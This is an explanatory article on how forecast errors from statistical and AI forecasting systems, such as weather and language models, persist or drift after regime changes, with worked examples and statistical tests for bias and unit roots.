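# Persistent and drifting errors in AI forecasting systems when the world changes

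## What does it mean for a forecaster's errors to persist or drift?

Forecasting means stating in advance what a quantity will be or how likely an event is. Weather services, central banks, shops and hospitals all depend on it, and machines now do much of the work. Most machine forecasters learn from records of the past. A weather model learns from decades of past weather, a sales model from old receipts, and a language model from text written before a certain date. These records don't reflect later changes in the world.

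At best, a forecasting system's errors stay small and scattered, too high one day and too low the next. They may also err permanently in one direction, or grow with every year since training. Statisticians name these patterns mostly by whether the errors keep the same average, spread and relation to one another over time.

### What the machine forecasters work from

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems built on language models, describes every forecasting task by the information available strictly before the forecast is made and by the question, which sets the target and how far ahead it lies. Machine forecasters differ greatly in the information they receive.

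Statistical models are the oldest kind of forecaster. Exponential smoothing, for instance, forecasts with an average of past values that gives the most weight to recent ones. Such a model uses the history of the series, sometimes with a few related series, and has only a few parameters, which an analyst can re-estimate whenever new figures come in. Xu and colleagues note that these models remain strong baselines and need little computation, but they cannot use a news report unless somebody first turns it into numbers.

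The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI weather model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based model. According to *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026), AIFS takes the state of the whole atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours ahead. It then repeats the step using its own output as input, so a ten-day forecast needs forty steps. All its other information, including what a normal January looks like, is stored in parameters that its developers set using data from 1979 to 2022.

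Pretrained time-series models use an approach from language models. Developers train one large network on many unrelated series, and users then apply it to their own series by supplying recent data as context, without changing the parameters. *Chronos-2* (2025), from researchers at Amazon, presents a model of this kind that also accepts related series, such as prices alongside sales. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) presents Google's equivalent.

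Language models can put probabilities on events that have no numerical history, such as whether a parliament will pass a law. On its own, a model has only the wording of the question and what it learned in training. Retrieval adds recent documents or search results, so the model may have this morning's news even if its training ended a year ago.

### The terms, with numbers

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If the forecast was 20 °C and the day reached 22 °C, the error is +2 °C. For a yes/no event, the outcome counts as 1 or 0, so a forecast of 0.7 has an error of +0.3 if the event happens and −0.7 if it does not. Many meteorologists instead subtract the outcome from the forecast. For example, *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) reports an error of −0.35 K for two-day forecasts of winter land temperatures by FourCastNet, an AI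 weather model from Nvidia. As outcome minus forecast, that is +0.35 K, meaning actual temperatures were higher than forecast.

The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* defines an "error" as the unpredictable part of an observation, not a mistake. This definition fits a good forecaster. But if a forecaster's errors tend to be in the same direction week after week, they are partly predictable, and someone who had tracked them could have improved the next forecast.

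A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the time it predicts. A weather forecast made on Monday for Thursday has a horizon of three days.

Bias is an average forecast error that differs from zero. Errors of +2, +1, +3 and +2 have a bias of +2. Errors of +10 and −10 have no bias, though both forecasts were poor.

The Brier score measures the quality of probability forecasts as the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better, as Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) do in *Forecasting*.

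Persistence, or autocorrelation, is the tendency of an error to resemble the errors before it. It is measured on a scale from −1 to 1 and depends on the order of the errors. The errors 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 have an autocorrelation of 0.54 between each error and the next. In the order 3, −3, 2, −2, 1, −1, the same errors have an autocorrelation of −0.79. Real series can be far more persistent than the first example. In *All Change!*, a policy paper on economic data, Hendry and Pretis calculate that the level of British wages in any year has a correlation of 0.97 with the level twenty years earlier.

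Errors are stationary if their mean, variance and correlation over time do not change. If a forecaster's errors averaged 0 with a typical size of 2 in 2015, they look stationary if the same is true in 2025, but not if they average 3 by then. Hendry and Pretis describe a stationary series as "ahistorical", because any stretch of it resembles any other, whatever the date. Few things in society are stationary. The average age at death in London, for example, was around 45 in the 1860s and is now close to 80.

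A series has a unit root when its shocks never fade. Suppose each error equals some fraction of the previous error plus a new random shock. If the fraction is one half, a shock of 8 contributes 4 to the next error, then 2, then 1. If the fraction is exactly one, the shock contributes 8 to every later error, and the series is a random walk, with no level to return to. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2026) point out in *Random walk* that such a series can show a rising trend, a falling one, or a trend that changes direction. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the walk will typically be about 10 away from its start after a hundred steps, and about 100 after ten thousand.

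A regime change, or break, is a lasting change in the process that generates the outcomes. Hendry and Pretis call a change in the average level a location shift. Suppose a shop sells 100 loaves a day until a rival opens across the street, and 80 a day afterwards. A forecaster that keeps predicting 100 then has an error of −20 every day, which is the simplest way a change in the world can produce bias.

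A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. ECMWF trained the second version of its ensemble model, AIFS ENS, on data that run to 2024, so a forecast for June 2026 lies about a year and a half past the cutoff. A fair test must also start after the cutoff. A language model's training text may contain the answer to any question settled earlier, so a good score on such questions may come from memory. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage.

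Most of a model's training data can be much older than its cutoff. Landsberg and Barnes report that FourCastNet was trained on data from 1979 to 2015, centred on about 1997. They tested it on the winters of 2020 to 2025, roughly five to ten years after its cutoff and about 25 years after its average training example.

### Five patterns of error

The following series are invented. Each row gives a forecaster's errors at eight successive dates, always at the same horizon.

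| Pattern | Errors at dates 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Random errors around zero | +1, +2, −1, +1, +2, −2, −1, −2 |
| Constant bias | +4, +5, +2, +4, +5, +1, +2, +1 |
| Steadily growing bias | +2, +4, +2, +5, +7, +4, +6, +6 |
| Random walk | +1, +3, +2, +3, +5, +3, +2, 0 |
| Rising variance, no bias | +1, −1, −2, +2, +4, −4, −6, +6 |

The random errors average zero, and knowing one barely helps predict the next (their autocorrelation is 0.05), so a forecaster with errors like these can gain little from studying them.

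The constant-bias row is the same series with 3 added to every entry. This raises the mean squared error from 2.5 to 11.5, and the whole increase is the square of the bias. The errors are still stationary, and their autocorrelation is still 0.05 because calculating it involves subtracting the mean. Stationary errors can therefore be harmful, since a system can be wrong in the same direction forever and still meet the definition. Here, adding 3 to every forecast would remove the bias.

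In the row with growing bias, the added bias is 1 at the first date, 2 at the second, and so on up to 8. Adding a fixed 3 to the forecasts would help at first and then fall short. This is simple drift, and one would expect it if the world were steadily moving away from the training data.

The random walk is harder to interpret. Its first five errors were 1, 3, 2, 3 and 5, which might well have looked like a growing bias. Three dates later the error was 0, but it could as easily have been 10. A random walk has no fixed bias to remove and no trend to extrapolate, so the latest error is the most useful guide to the next one. Eight values are far too few to distinguish a random walk from a growing bias, which is why statisticians have developed formal tests for this.

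In the last row, the errors cancel out over the first four dates and again over the last four, so neither half has any bias. But the mean squared error rises from 2.5 to 26, which a check of the average error alone would not detect.

Errors can also grow because the task itself gets harder. In *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025), the errors of two forecasting models rose sharply whenever the series held less information useful for prediction, a change the paper calls "predictability drift". Comparing a model with a different kind of forecaster helps separate this cause from a fault in the model. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026), the AI models' errors peaked in 2020 and were lower in 2021 and 2022. The errors of ECMWF's physics-based forecast, which has no comparable training cutoff, rose and fell in much the same way,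 so the more likely explanation is that 2020 was a difficult year to forecast.

Whether errors persist or drift depends on both the forecaster and the series being forecast. Suppose the random-walk row were a price, measured from some starting point. A forecaster that always answers 0 would have the random walk as its errors. A forecaster that always repeats the latest price would have errors of +2, −1, +1, +2, −2, −1 and −2, which is the random-errors row from its second date on. The price is non-stationary in both cases, but only the first forecaster's errors are non-stationary, because the second forecaster uses fresh input.

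### Two meanings of "errors accumulate"

Suppose a model underestimates the water flowing into a reservoir by one unit every day. Its daily error stays at 1, so its forecasts are as accurate in December as they were in January. But the running total of its errors reaches 365 by the end of the year and will keep growing without limit if nobody intervenes. That total is a serious problem for the engineer, since the reservoir holds all that unplanned water.

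The other meaning is that each error is larger than the last, such as 1 today, 2 tomorrow and 3 the day after, so the forecaster itself is getting worse. The running total also grows, and faster (1, 3, 6), so a growing total is not enough to distinguish the two situations.

Unbiased errors also accumulate, but more slowly than a constant error. The random-walk row in the table is the running total of the random errors above it. After a hundred days, independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 1 will typically add up to about 10 in either direction, compared with exactly 100 for a constant error of 1.

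A weather model's errors usually grow with the forecast horizon, and this growth can be mistaken for ageing. AIFS works from its own output after the first six hours, so an early mistake can carry forward into day five or day ten. The next forecast starts again from a fresh estimate of the atmosphere, so this growth is not evidence that the model is ageing. Checking for ageing requires comparing forecasts with the same horizon, such as the three-day forecasts of 2021 and 2026.

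### Frozen, retrained and successive systems

A frozen forecaster is a system whose parameters are not updated after training, although it may still receive fresh inputs. *Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026), for example, presents a method that uses a frozen forecaster's past errors, once the outcomes are known, to adjust its next forecasts. A frozen model's circumstances can still change. ECMWF recently changed how it estimates the current state of the atmosphere, which is the starting point for its AI weather model, AIFS. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when the older AIFS forecast the same weather from the new estimates, its errors in near-surface temperature grew by up to 20%, even though the model itself had not changed.

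A regularly retrained forecaster keeps its design while its operators refit the parameters on newer data. Retailers routinely do this. In *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025), the best interval between refits for single-number forecasts was three to four weeks on one public sales dataset and eight to ten weeks on another. Forecasts of a range of outcomes needed refitting more often, about every two weeks on the first dataset and every four weeks on the second. More retraining is therefore not always better. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), retraining less often did not make the forecasts less stable, where stability means how little the forecast for a given date changes from one update to the next.

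Suppose that a model's bias grows by 1 every month after training and that retraining removes it completely. Over six months, the bias is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 without retraining and 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 with retraining after every third month. The bias drifts in both cases, but it grows without limit only if the model is never retrained. Real retraining may remove only part of the error. After ECMWF's developers retrained AIFS with five months of data from the new system, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, still found Arctic temperature errors about 30% larger than before the change, measured against ECMWF's own estimates of the weather.

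A succession of ever newer systems is different again. Here the user drops one model for the next, and the public record of "AI forecasting" is a chain of different models. In this invented example every system gets worse by 1 each year:

| Average size of error | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System released in 2023 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| System released in 2024 | | 3 | 4 |
| System released in 2025 | | | 2 |

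Someone who always uses the newest system sees errors of 4, 3 and 2, while someone who stays with the 2023 system sees errors of 4, 5 and 6. They can truthfully give opposite answers about whether machine forecasts are getting worse.

A new release often combines a new design with newer data, so it is hard to tell which caused the improvement. To separate the two, Moldovan and colleagues also trained the new version of AIFS on a smaller dataset that ended in 2020. Its upper-air scores fell close to those of the previous version, so most of the gain had come from the additional data. They recommend frequent updates for this reason. However, the larger dataset not only ran to 2022 but also added the years 2016 to 2018 to the last stage of training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from newer data and how much from more data.

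## Why does a change in the world produce a run of errors in the same direction?

A model trained on past data has a built-in normal level, even if its developers never specified one. If the real level moves but the model's does not, outcomes will tend to fall on the same side of the forecasts for as long as the gap lasts.

The British economists David Hendry and Michael Clements developed much of the theory of how this happens. They wanted to explain forecast failure, which they define as forecasts turning out much worse than a model's past performance had suggested. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, assume that models are simplified and wrong in many ways, and that economies evolve and sometimes shift suddenly. The textbook theory of their day instead assumed that the forecasting model describes the economy well and that the economy's structure stays roughly the same.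 Under those assumptions, the model that best fits the past also forecasts best, and failures should be rare.

### Nine sources of error

Hendry and Clements list nine things that can make a forecast wrong. The table illustrates each with a bakery's sales model.

| Source of error | At the bakery | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The average level or trend shifts | A rival opens and sales drop | Lasting bias |
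| Other coefficients change | Rain starts to affect sales more than before | Mostly more scatter |
| The model has the wrong level or trend terms | It leaves out steady growth | Lasting bias |
| The model has the wrong variables | It leaves out rain | More scatter |
| Poor estimate of the level or trend | The data cover only a few weeks | Bias |
| Poor estimate of other coefficients | The data include few rainy days | More scatter |
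| Mismeasured data | Yesterday's recorded sales are too low | Can act like a shift in level |
| The size of random shocks changes | Sales become more erratic | More scatter |
| Shocks add up over the forecast horizon | Next month is harder to forecast than tomorrow | More scatter at long horizons |

They consider the first source the most damaging by far, and the next most serious are those that imitate it.

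Leaving out rain does little harm. The model forecasts too high on wet days and too low on dry ones, but its estimate of average sales already reflects the usual share of wet days, so the errors cancel. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, prove this for a stationary world. They also show that if every parameter except the average level changes, the forecasts become less precise but stay unbiased. But even a researcher who had found the exact process behind the data would make biased forecasts after the average level shifted.

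An omitted variable causes bias if its average changes. If the town's climate became wetter, the bakery model would forecast too high from then on, even though its customers had not changed.

Hendry (2008) reaches the same conclusion in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* by splitting the forecast error algebraically. Only two of the pieces have a nonzero average, one from a shift in the long-run mean after estimation and one from a model that had the wrong mean to begin with. Almost all estimation methods force the errors on the training data to average zero, which removes the second piece and leaves the shift.

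The record of economic forecasting partly supports this theory. Hendry and Clements cite a study of the Norwegian central bank's model in which crude extrapolations, which fitted the past badly, forecast better than the model up to four quarters ahead, as one would expect if the model's normal level was out of date. At twelve quarters the bank's model forecast better, because the crude methods' errors were more scattered. Other evidence they cite is less favourable. Simple no-change forecasts did relatively poorly in some work, and a survey of British forecasts found that published model forecasts generally beat simple statistical rivals.

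### The arithmetic of a shifted average

The central case needs only one equation. Suppose a quantity y tends to return to an average m:

y(t) = m + r(y(t−1) − m) + noise

The number r, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly y returns to m. If m is 100, r is 0.8 and y is 110 today, the best forecast for tomorrow is 108.

Now let the true average rise by d, to m + d, while the forecaster keeps using m. The next outcome will on average be (m + d) + r(y − m − d), and the forecast is m + r(y − m). Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves

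expected error = d − rd = (1 − r)d.

The expected error doesn't depend on the latest value y, so it is the same in every period after the change. With r = 0.8 and d = 5, it is 1.0.

To forecast h steps ahead, the model applies r a total of h times, so the expected error is (1 − r^h)d. At twelve steps, 0.8^12 is about 0.07 and the expected error is 4.66, nearly the whole shift. The table shows this without the noise.

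| Periods after the change | Outcome | One-step forecast | Error | Twelve-step forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.00 | 100.00 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 101.80 | 100.80 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 102.44 | 101.44 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 2.44 |
| 12 | 104.66 | 103.66 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 4.66 |
| 50 | 105.00 | 104.00 | 1.00 | 100.34 | 4.66 |

The one-step forecasts have fairly small errors because they start from the latest outcome, which already contains most of the change. The twelve-step forecasts also start there, but the model predicts that almost all of the departure from 100 will fade within twelve periods, so they end up near the old average. The same model can therefore look nearly accurate at a short horizon and badly biased at a long one.

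After the change, the one-step errors are stationary with a mean of 1, like the constant-bias series earlier, but they are not stationary over the whole history because their mean jumped from 0 to 1.

Equilibrium-correction models, a large class of economic models, have the same weakness. They forecast that variables will return to a long-run relationship, such as the one between people's money holdings and their incomes. Castle and colleagues point out that after this relationship shifts, the models keep correcting towards the old equilibrium, however far away the new one is.

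Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, gives an example from Britain. A model of how much money people held in cash and current accounts treated a market interest rate as the cost of holding it. A 1984 act legalised interest on chequing accounts, which paid about 7.5% on average over the following years, so holding money became much cheaper. Hendry used the model to make twenty quarterly forecasts of money growth, from mid-1984 to mid-1989. Almost none of the outcomes fell within two standard errors of the forecast, and the model forecast a large fall during the largest rise in the data. A second version, which subtracted the interest paid on the accounts from the market rate, did well over the same period. But it used interest rates that a forecaster would not have known in advance, and in a full system of equations the break reappeared in the equation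 for those rates.

### An average that keeps moving

A single jump in the true average produces a constant bias. If the average instead rises by a fixed amount g every period, the gap between it and the forecaster's m after t periods is gt, and the one-step bias is (1 − r)gt. With g = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the bias grows by 0.1 each period, reaching 1 after ten periods and 5 after fifty. This is the growing bias in the invented series earlier. At a horizon of twelve steps, the bias grows by about 0.47 each period.

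If the average follows a random walk, so does the gap, and the forecast errors have a unit root. This can be hard to notice for a long time. If the average's random steps have a standard deviation of 1, it will typically have moved about 10 after a hundred periods, but with r = 0.8 only a fifth of that, about 2, appears in the one-step error. If the ordinary noise also has a standard deviation of 2, someone looking at the errors could easily miss the random walk.

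At r = 1 the bias disappears, because (1 − r)d is zero. The forecast is then the latest value and does not depend on the old average. This is why crude no-change forecasts can still work after a break that makes a better model fail. They are noisier, though, because each forecast carries the latest random shock forward in full.

### How much does re-estimation help?

So far the forecaster has never updated m. Suppose instead that the baker forecasts each day's sales with the average of all past days. After 300 days at 100 loaves, the rival opens and sales drop to 80. With n old observations and k new ones, the new level has a weight of k/(n + k) in the average, so n/(n + k) of the shift remains uncorrected.

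After 30 days the forecast is still 98.2 and the error is −18.2. After 300 days, when half the data come from the new regime, the error is −10. The error takes 2,700 days, more than seven years, to shrink to −2. Although the baker updates the forecast every day, almost every error in those seven years could be in the same direction.

A rolling window, which uses only the latest observations, adapts faster. With a 28-day window, half the shift remains in the forecast error after 14 days and none after 28. Exponential smoothing also reduces the weight of old observations, but gradually. If the newest day has a weight of 0.2, 0.8^k of the shift remains after k days, or about 11% after ten days.

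When nothing changes, averaging over fewer days makes the estimate less accurate. If daily sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20 loaves, a 300-day average is typically off by about 1.2 loaves and a 28-day average by about 3.8. The best window therefore depends on how often breaks occur and how large they are. According to Hendry's 2005 paper, breaks have occurred roughly 15% of the time in annual British GDP data since 1880.

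A rolling window also lags behind a steady decline. If sales fall by one loaf every day, a 28-day average uses data that are 14.5 days old on average, so the error settles at −14.5 loaves. Averaging all past days is worse, because the data get older on average every day and the bias keeps growing. If the true level follows a random walk, the errors from a rolling window are stationary, because shocks older than the window affect the forecast and the outcome equally.

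The same arithmetic applies roughly to machine learning. Developers who retrain a large model on an ever longer archive are like the baker who averages everything, unless they give recent years more weight or the model's inputs reveal the new level.

### When outcomes wander, forecasts must wander with them

Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them is stationary, which means they wander but stay together. The usual illustration is a person walking a dog. Neither has a fixed place to return to, but the distance between them stays within the length of the lead.

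In forecasting, the relevant combination is the forecast error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. If the outcomes have a unit root and the forecast stays near a fixed level, the errors wander too, as in the price example earlier. If the forecast follows the outcomes but moves only 0.9 for every 1, the errors equal a tenth of the outcome plus something stationary, so they still have a unit root. The errors are stationary only if the forecast moves one for one with the outcomes.

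A model normally needs recent outcomes among its inputs, or something that moves closely with them, to follow a wandering series. A model whose only input is the date can follow a trend it learned in training, but not a series that wanders.

Seeing recent outcomes isn't enough by itself to prevent these errors, though. The forecaster in the derivation above sees the latest value every period, but its one-step forecast is 20 + 0.8y, which changes by only 0.8 when y changes by 1. If y drifts from 100 to 200 because its true average has drifted, the forecast reaches only 180. The one-step error of 20 is a fifth of what it would be if the forecast had stayed at 100, but it still grows as the average drifts.

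Some series are neither stationary nor a random walk. They have long memory, meaning that the effects of a shock fade so slowly that they still matter after a very long time. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) derives how this persistence passes from a series to its forecasts and then to the squared forecast errors. Errors can therefore be highly persistent without having a unit root.

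The theory can be tested on the records of machine forecasters. When outcomes have moved steadily away from the training data, the errors of a system that follows recent outcomes one for one may be biased but should not grow with the time since training. If a system's forecasts are instead tied to a level in its training data, its errors should grow with that time even at a fixed forecast horizon, and grow more at longer horizons. A language model that answers without retrieval is close to the second kind of system. A weather model that starts from today's atmosphere should be closer to the first, at least for short forecasts.

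Clements and Hendry worked this out for linear models with an explicit average, but a neural network has no single parameter m that holds this average. Its normal level is spread over millions of parameters and may depend on the inputs in complicated ways. A network trained on many series at very different levels might also have learned to estimate the level from recent data, in which case it would behave as if r were close to 1. The prediction for neural networks therefore rests on an analogy and could be wrong.

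### When relationships change instead of levels

Suppose the average stays at 100 but r, the share of a deviation from the average that carries over to the next period, falls from 0.8 to 0.5. When the series is at 104, the old model forecasts 103.2, but the next value averages 102, so the forecast is too high by 1.2 on average. At 96, it is too low by the same amount. These errors cancel in the long run, but they tend to keep the same sign while the series stays on one side of its average. A changed relationship can therefore produce a run of errors in the same direction without a lasting bias.

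A small change in how strongly today's value depends on yesterday's can also move the average a lot. The same model can be written as y(t) = 20 + 0.8y(t−1) + noise, which has an average of 100. If the 0.8 becomes 0.85 and the 20 stays the same, the average rises to 133. Hendry's 2008 paper counts this location shift as an induced shift.

The cancelling also depends on the predictors staying near their own averages. Hendry gives an example in which the exchange rate determines a country's output until a break, after which a different variable does. Both variables follow random walks. Regressing output on both variables over the whole period gives a mixture of the old and new relationships. With 100 observations before the break and 20 after, Hendry's formula gives the old relationship a weight of 0.69 in the forecasts. The errors depend on how far apart the two variables have drifted, so they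 can be large and last long. After the break, repeating the latest output figure is unbiased on average, even though it ignores the true cause.

Modern machine-learning models often have more parameters than observations, which statisticians call overparametrized. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, study what happens to linear models of this kind when the link between predictors and outcome changes after training. Let c be the number of parameters divided by the number of observations, and let the noise have a variance of s². Let D be the squared size of the change in the coefficients and B the squared size of the new coefficients. If the model sees all the relevant predictors, and these are uncorrelated with equal variance, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately

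- s²c/(1 − c) + D, if c is below 1
- s²/(c − 1) + D/c + (1 − 1/c)B, if c is above 1

When s² = 1, B = 8 and D = 4, a small model with c = 0.5 has a squared error of 1 without the change and 5 with it. For a large model with c = 4, the error rises from 6.3 to 7.3. The change adds less error to the large model because that model had learned only a quarter of the old relationship, which is also why its error is higher overall. Extra parameters therefore give no real protection here.

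These formulas assume that the predictors average zero, so the change makes the errors more scattered but adds no lasting bias. But economic predictors such as interest rates can stay high or low for years, and the errors would then keep the same sign for years.

Coqueret and Laguerre also looked for such changes in American stock-market data. They related monthly returns to economic indicators over rolling fifteen-year windows and searched for dates when the estimated coefficients changed. The clearest break was in December 1982, with others in November 1963 and January 2002. The number of breaks found depends on the settings, and the algorithm detected far more when the minimum gap between breaks was shorter.

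They then tested a trading strategy that refits a model with 600 parameters to the latest twelve months of data. In one setting it earned an average of 7.24% a month in 2005–2019 but only 0.52% in 1975–1989. To measure how much of the weakness came from changing relationships, they generated artificial returns from the estimated coefficients, and the strategy did substantially better on these. But the artificial returns contain no random noise, which alone would make them easier to predict, so the comparison probably overstates how much changing relationships hurt the strategy.

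### Why an ideal learner also errs in one direction

A forecaster that learns well can still make a run of errors in the same direction. Suppose the baker knows that sales either remain at 100 loaves a day or have dropped to 80, and gives the drop a 5% chance. The best forecast for the first day is 99. If sales have dropped, the average error of that forecast is −19.

Daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 20, so one day at 80 is weak evidence of a drop. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, six days with sales of exactly 80 raise the probability of a drop to 51% and lower the forecast to 89.7. After ten such days the probability is 89% and the forecast is 82.3. Every error has been negative, even though the baker has used each observation as well as anyone could.

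These errors are biased only among the cases in which sales dropped. In the other 95% of cases, sales still average 100, and the first-day forecast of 99 is too low by 1. The average error is 0.05 × (−19) + 0.95 × 1 = 0, so the ideal forecaster is unbiased across all the occasions on which a drop might have happened. An observer who studies only famous breaks will find bias even in an ideal forecaster. How quickly the errors shrink is a better test, because a frozen forecaster's errors in the same situation would not shrink at all.

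In practice, an odd figure may also be a mistake in the data. The newest economic data are usually the least accurate, according to Hendry's 2005 paper. The next forecast should ignore yesterday's low sales if they were a recording error, but follow them if they were the start of a new regime. Adding the latest error to the next forecast, a common correction for bias, is right only in the second case.

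Longer forecast horizons make the run longer. Someone who forecasts twelve months ahead each month has twelve forecasts outstanding at any time. If the level shifts today, all twelve will tend to err in the same direction, even if the forecaster understands the change immediately and every later forecast is unbiased. Forecasters who issued year-ahead inflation forecasts before prices began rising quickly in 2021 were in this position.

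## Which statistical tests can show that errors persist?

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim such as "the errors average zero". The analyst calculates how often errors at least as extreme as the recorded ones would occur if the claim were true, and by convention rejects the claim if the answer is less than 5% of the time. The power of a test is its chance of rejecting a false claim. Tests of forecast errors often have low power, so a failure to reject may only mean that the record is short.

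Most of the tests can be tried on these twelve invented errors, all from forecasts at the same horizon:

0.2, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.9, 1.3, 0.8, 1.2, 1.1, 0.7

### Is the average error zero?

The mean-zero test models each error as e(t) = δ + noise, with the null hypothesis δ = 0. The test statistic is the average error divided by its standard error. At the 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic is beyond ±1.96 for a long record, or about ±2.2 for twelve errors.

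The twelve errors average 0.5. If they were independent, the standard error would be 0.16 and the statistic 3.0, which is clear evidence of bias. But errors that resemble their neighbours carry partly the same information, so their average is less certain than the ordinary formula implies. The usual remedy is to replace the variance in the formula with the long-run variance:

c(0) + 2 × [sum over k from 1 to M of (1 − k/M) × c(k)]

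Here c(k) is the covariance between errors k dates apart, and M is the bandwidth, which the analyst chooses. With M = 3, the standard error rises to 0.23 and the statistic falls to 2.2, at the threshold.

Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a stricter test in 1969. It fits the line

outcome = α + β × forecast + noise

and its null hypothesis is that α = 0 and β = 1 together. Holden and Peel pointed out in 1990 that a forecaster can be unbiased without meeting this condition. Suppose someone forecasts 1 and 3 by turns while the outcome is always 2. The errors are +1 and −1 and average zero, but the fitted line has α = 2 and β = 0. Holden and Peel's own test is the mean-zero test above, which is the Mincer-Zarnowitz line with β fixed at 1.

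Both tests can miss errors that cancel out. In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Seong and Lee (2025) applied them to half-yearly inflation figures from 1999 to 2024. The mean-zero test did not reject at the 5% level at any horizon from zero to four quarters. The Mincer-Zarnowitz test rejected only at four quarters, where α was 1.56 and β was 0.42. On the fitted line, inflation averaged about 2.4% after a forecast of 2% and about 3.2% after a forecast of 4%.

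Seong and Lee then separated the forecasts made when inflation was at or below the bank's target from those made when it was above. Both one quarter and three quarters ahead, the forecasts were too high when inflation started at or below target and too low when it started above, as if the bank expected inflation to return to target faster than it did. These two biases had cancelled out in the simple test. The three-quarter result rests on only 15 forecasts in one group and 10 in the other, so the direction of the bias is more believable than its size.

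Errors can also cancel over time. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2019) examined two-quarter-ahead forecasts of American inflation by the Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters. Both sets were too low during the 1970s and too high for the two decades after 1980. Over the full record, the Mincer-Zarnowitz test gave p-values of 0.81 and 0.80, meaning that results at least this far from the null hypothesis would occur about 80% of the time if it were true. Rossi also ran the test in rolling windows and compared the largest statistic with a threshold that allows for the repeated testing. This version rejected the null hypothesis for both sets of forecasts.

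### How much autocorrelation should an ideal forecaster have?

Forecast errors can be correlated over time even if the forecaster uses all available information. The error of a forecast made h periods ahead includes every shock that arrives between the forecast and the outcome. Two such forecasts made one period apart share h − 1 of those shocks, while forecasts made h periods apart share none. An ideal forecaster's errors can therefore be correlated up to lag h − 1, but should not be from lag h onwards.

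If the outcome is a random walk, the errors of ideal forecasts made h periods ahead have a correlation of (h − k)/h when the forecasts are k periods apart, for k up to h. For year-ahead forecasts issued every month, the correlation is 0.92 at one month apart, 0.5 at six months and 0 at twelve. If the outcome tends to return to its average, with the r = 0.8 used in the earlier derivation, the errors of ideal three-step forecasts have correlations of 0.64, 0.31 and 0 at lags one, two and three.

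Lag h is also the one that matters in practice. When a forecaster issues a year-ahead forecast today, the latest known year-ahead error comes from the forecast made a year ago. If that error helps predict the new one, the forecaster has failed to use available information.

The Ljung-Box test is a standard check for autocorrelation. Its null hypothesis is that the first m autocorrelations are all zero, and its statistic is

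Q = n(n + 2) × [sum over k from 1 to m of r(k)² / (n − k)]

where n is the number of errors and r(k) is their autocorrelation at lag k. Under the null hypothesis, Q exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time if m = 1, and 5.99 if m = 2. For forecasts more than one step ahead, even an ideal forecaster would fail the test, so the analyst should first thin the record to every h-th error. This is expensive, since ten years of monthly year-ahead forecasts shrink to ten errors.

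Suppose the twelve invented errors come from one-step forecasts. Their lag-one autocorrelation is 0.59 and Q is 5.3, so the test rejects the hypothesis of no autocorrelation. But neither half of the series shows positive persistence. The autocorrelation is −0.68 in the first six errors and −0.50 in the last six. Some of this negative autocorrelation comes from the shortness of the series, because six independent errors have an average measured autocorrelation of −1/6.

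The whole series looks persistent because its level changes once. The first six errors average 0 and the last six average 1. The calculation subtracts the overall average of 0.5, which leaves the first six errors negative and the last six positive. Ten of the eleven neighbouring pairs then have matching signs, all except the pair on either side of the change.

The two readings lead to different corrections. If the errors persist, the next one should be about 0.62, partway from the last error of 0.7 back to the overall average, but if there has been a shift, it should be 1.0. The Ljung-Box test doesn't show which reading is right. It also misses a constant bias, and because it squares the autocorrelations, it doesn't distinguish positive from negative ones.

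### Do the errors have a unit root?

The augmented Dickey-Fuller test has a unit root as its null hypothesis. It fits the equation

e(t) − e(t−1) = a + γe(t−1) + (earlier changes in e) + noise

If γ is zero, the level of the error does not affect its next change, so the error has no tendency to return to an average. If γ is negative, the error tends to return. The earlier changes are the "augmented" part of the test and account for short-lived autocorrelation. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error. Estimates of γ tend to be negative even when the true value is zero, so the 5% threshold is lower than usual, at −2.86 in long series and about −3 or below in short ones.

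The KPSS test, named after the initials of its four inventors, reverses the roles, with a stationary series as its null hypothesis. It subtracts the average from the errors and adds up the remainders from the start of the record, which gives a running total S(t) for each date. The statistic is

[sum over all dates of S(t)²] / (n² × long-run variance)

and the 5% threshold is 0.463. If the errors are stationary, the running total keeps turning back towards zero. If they wander, it moves far away.

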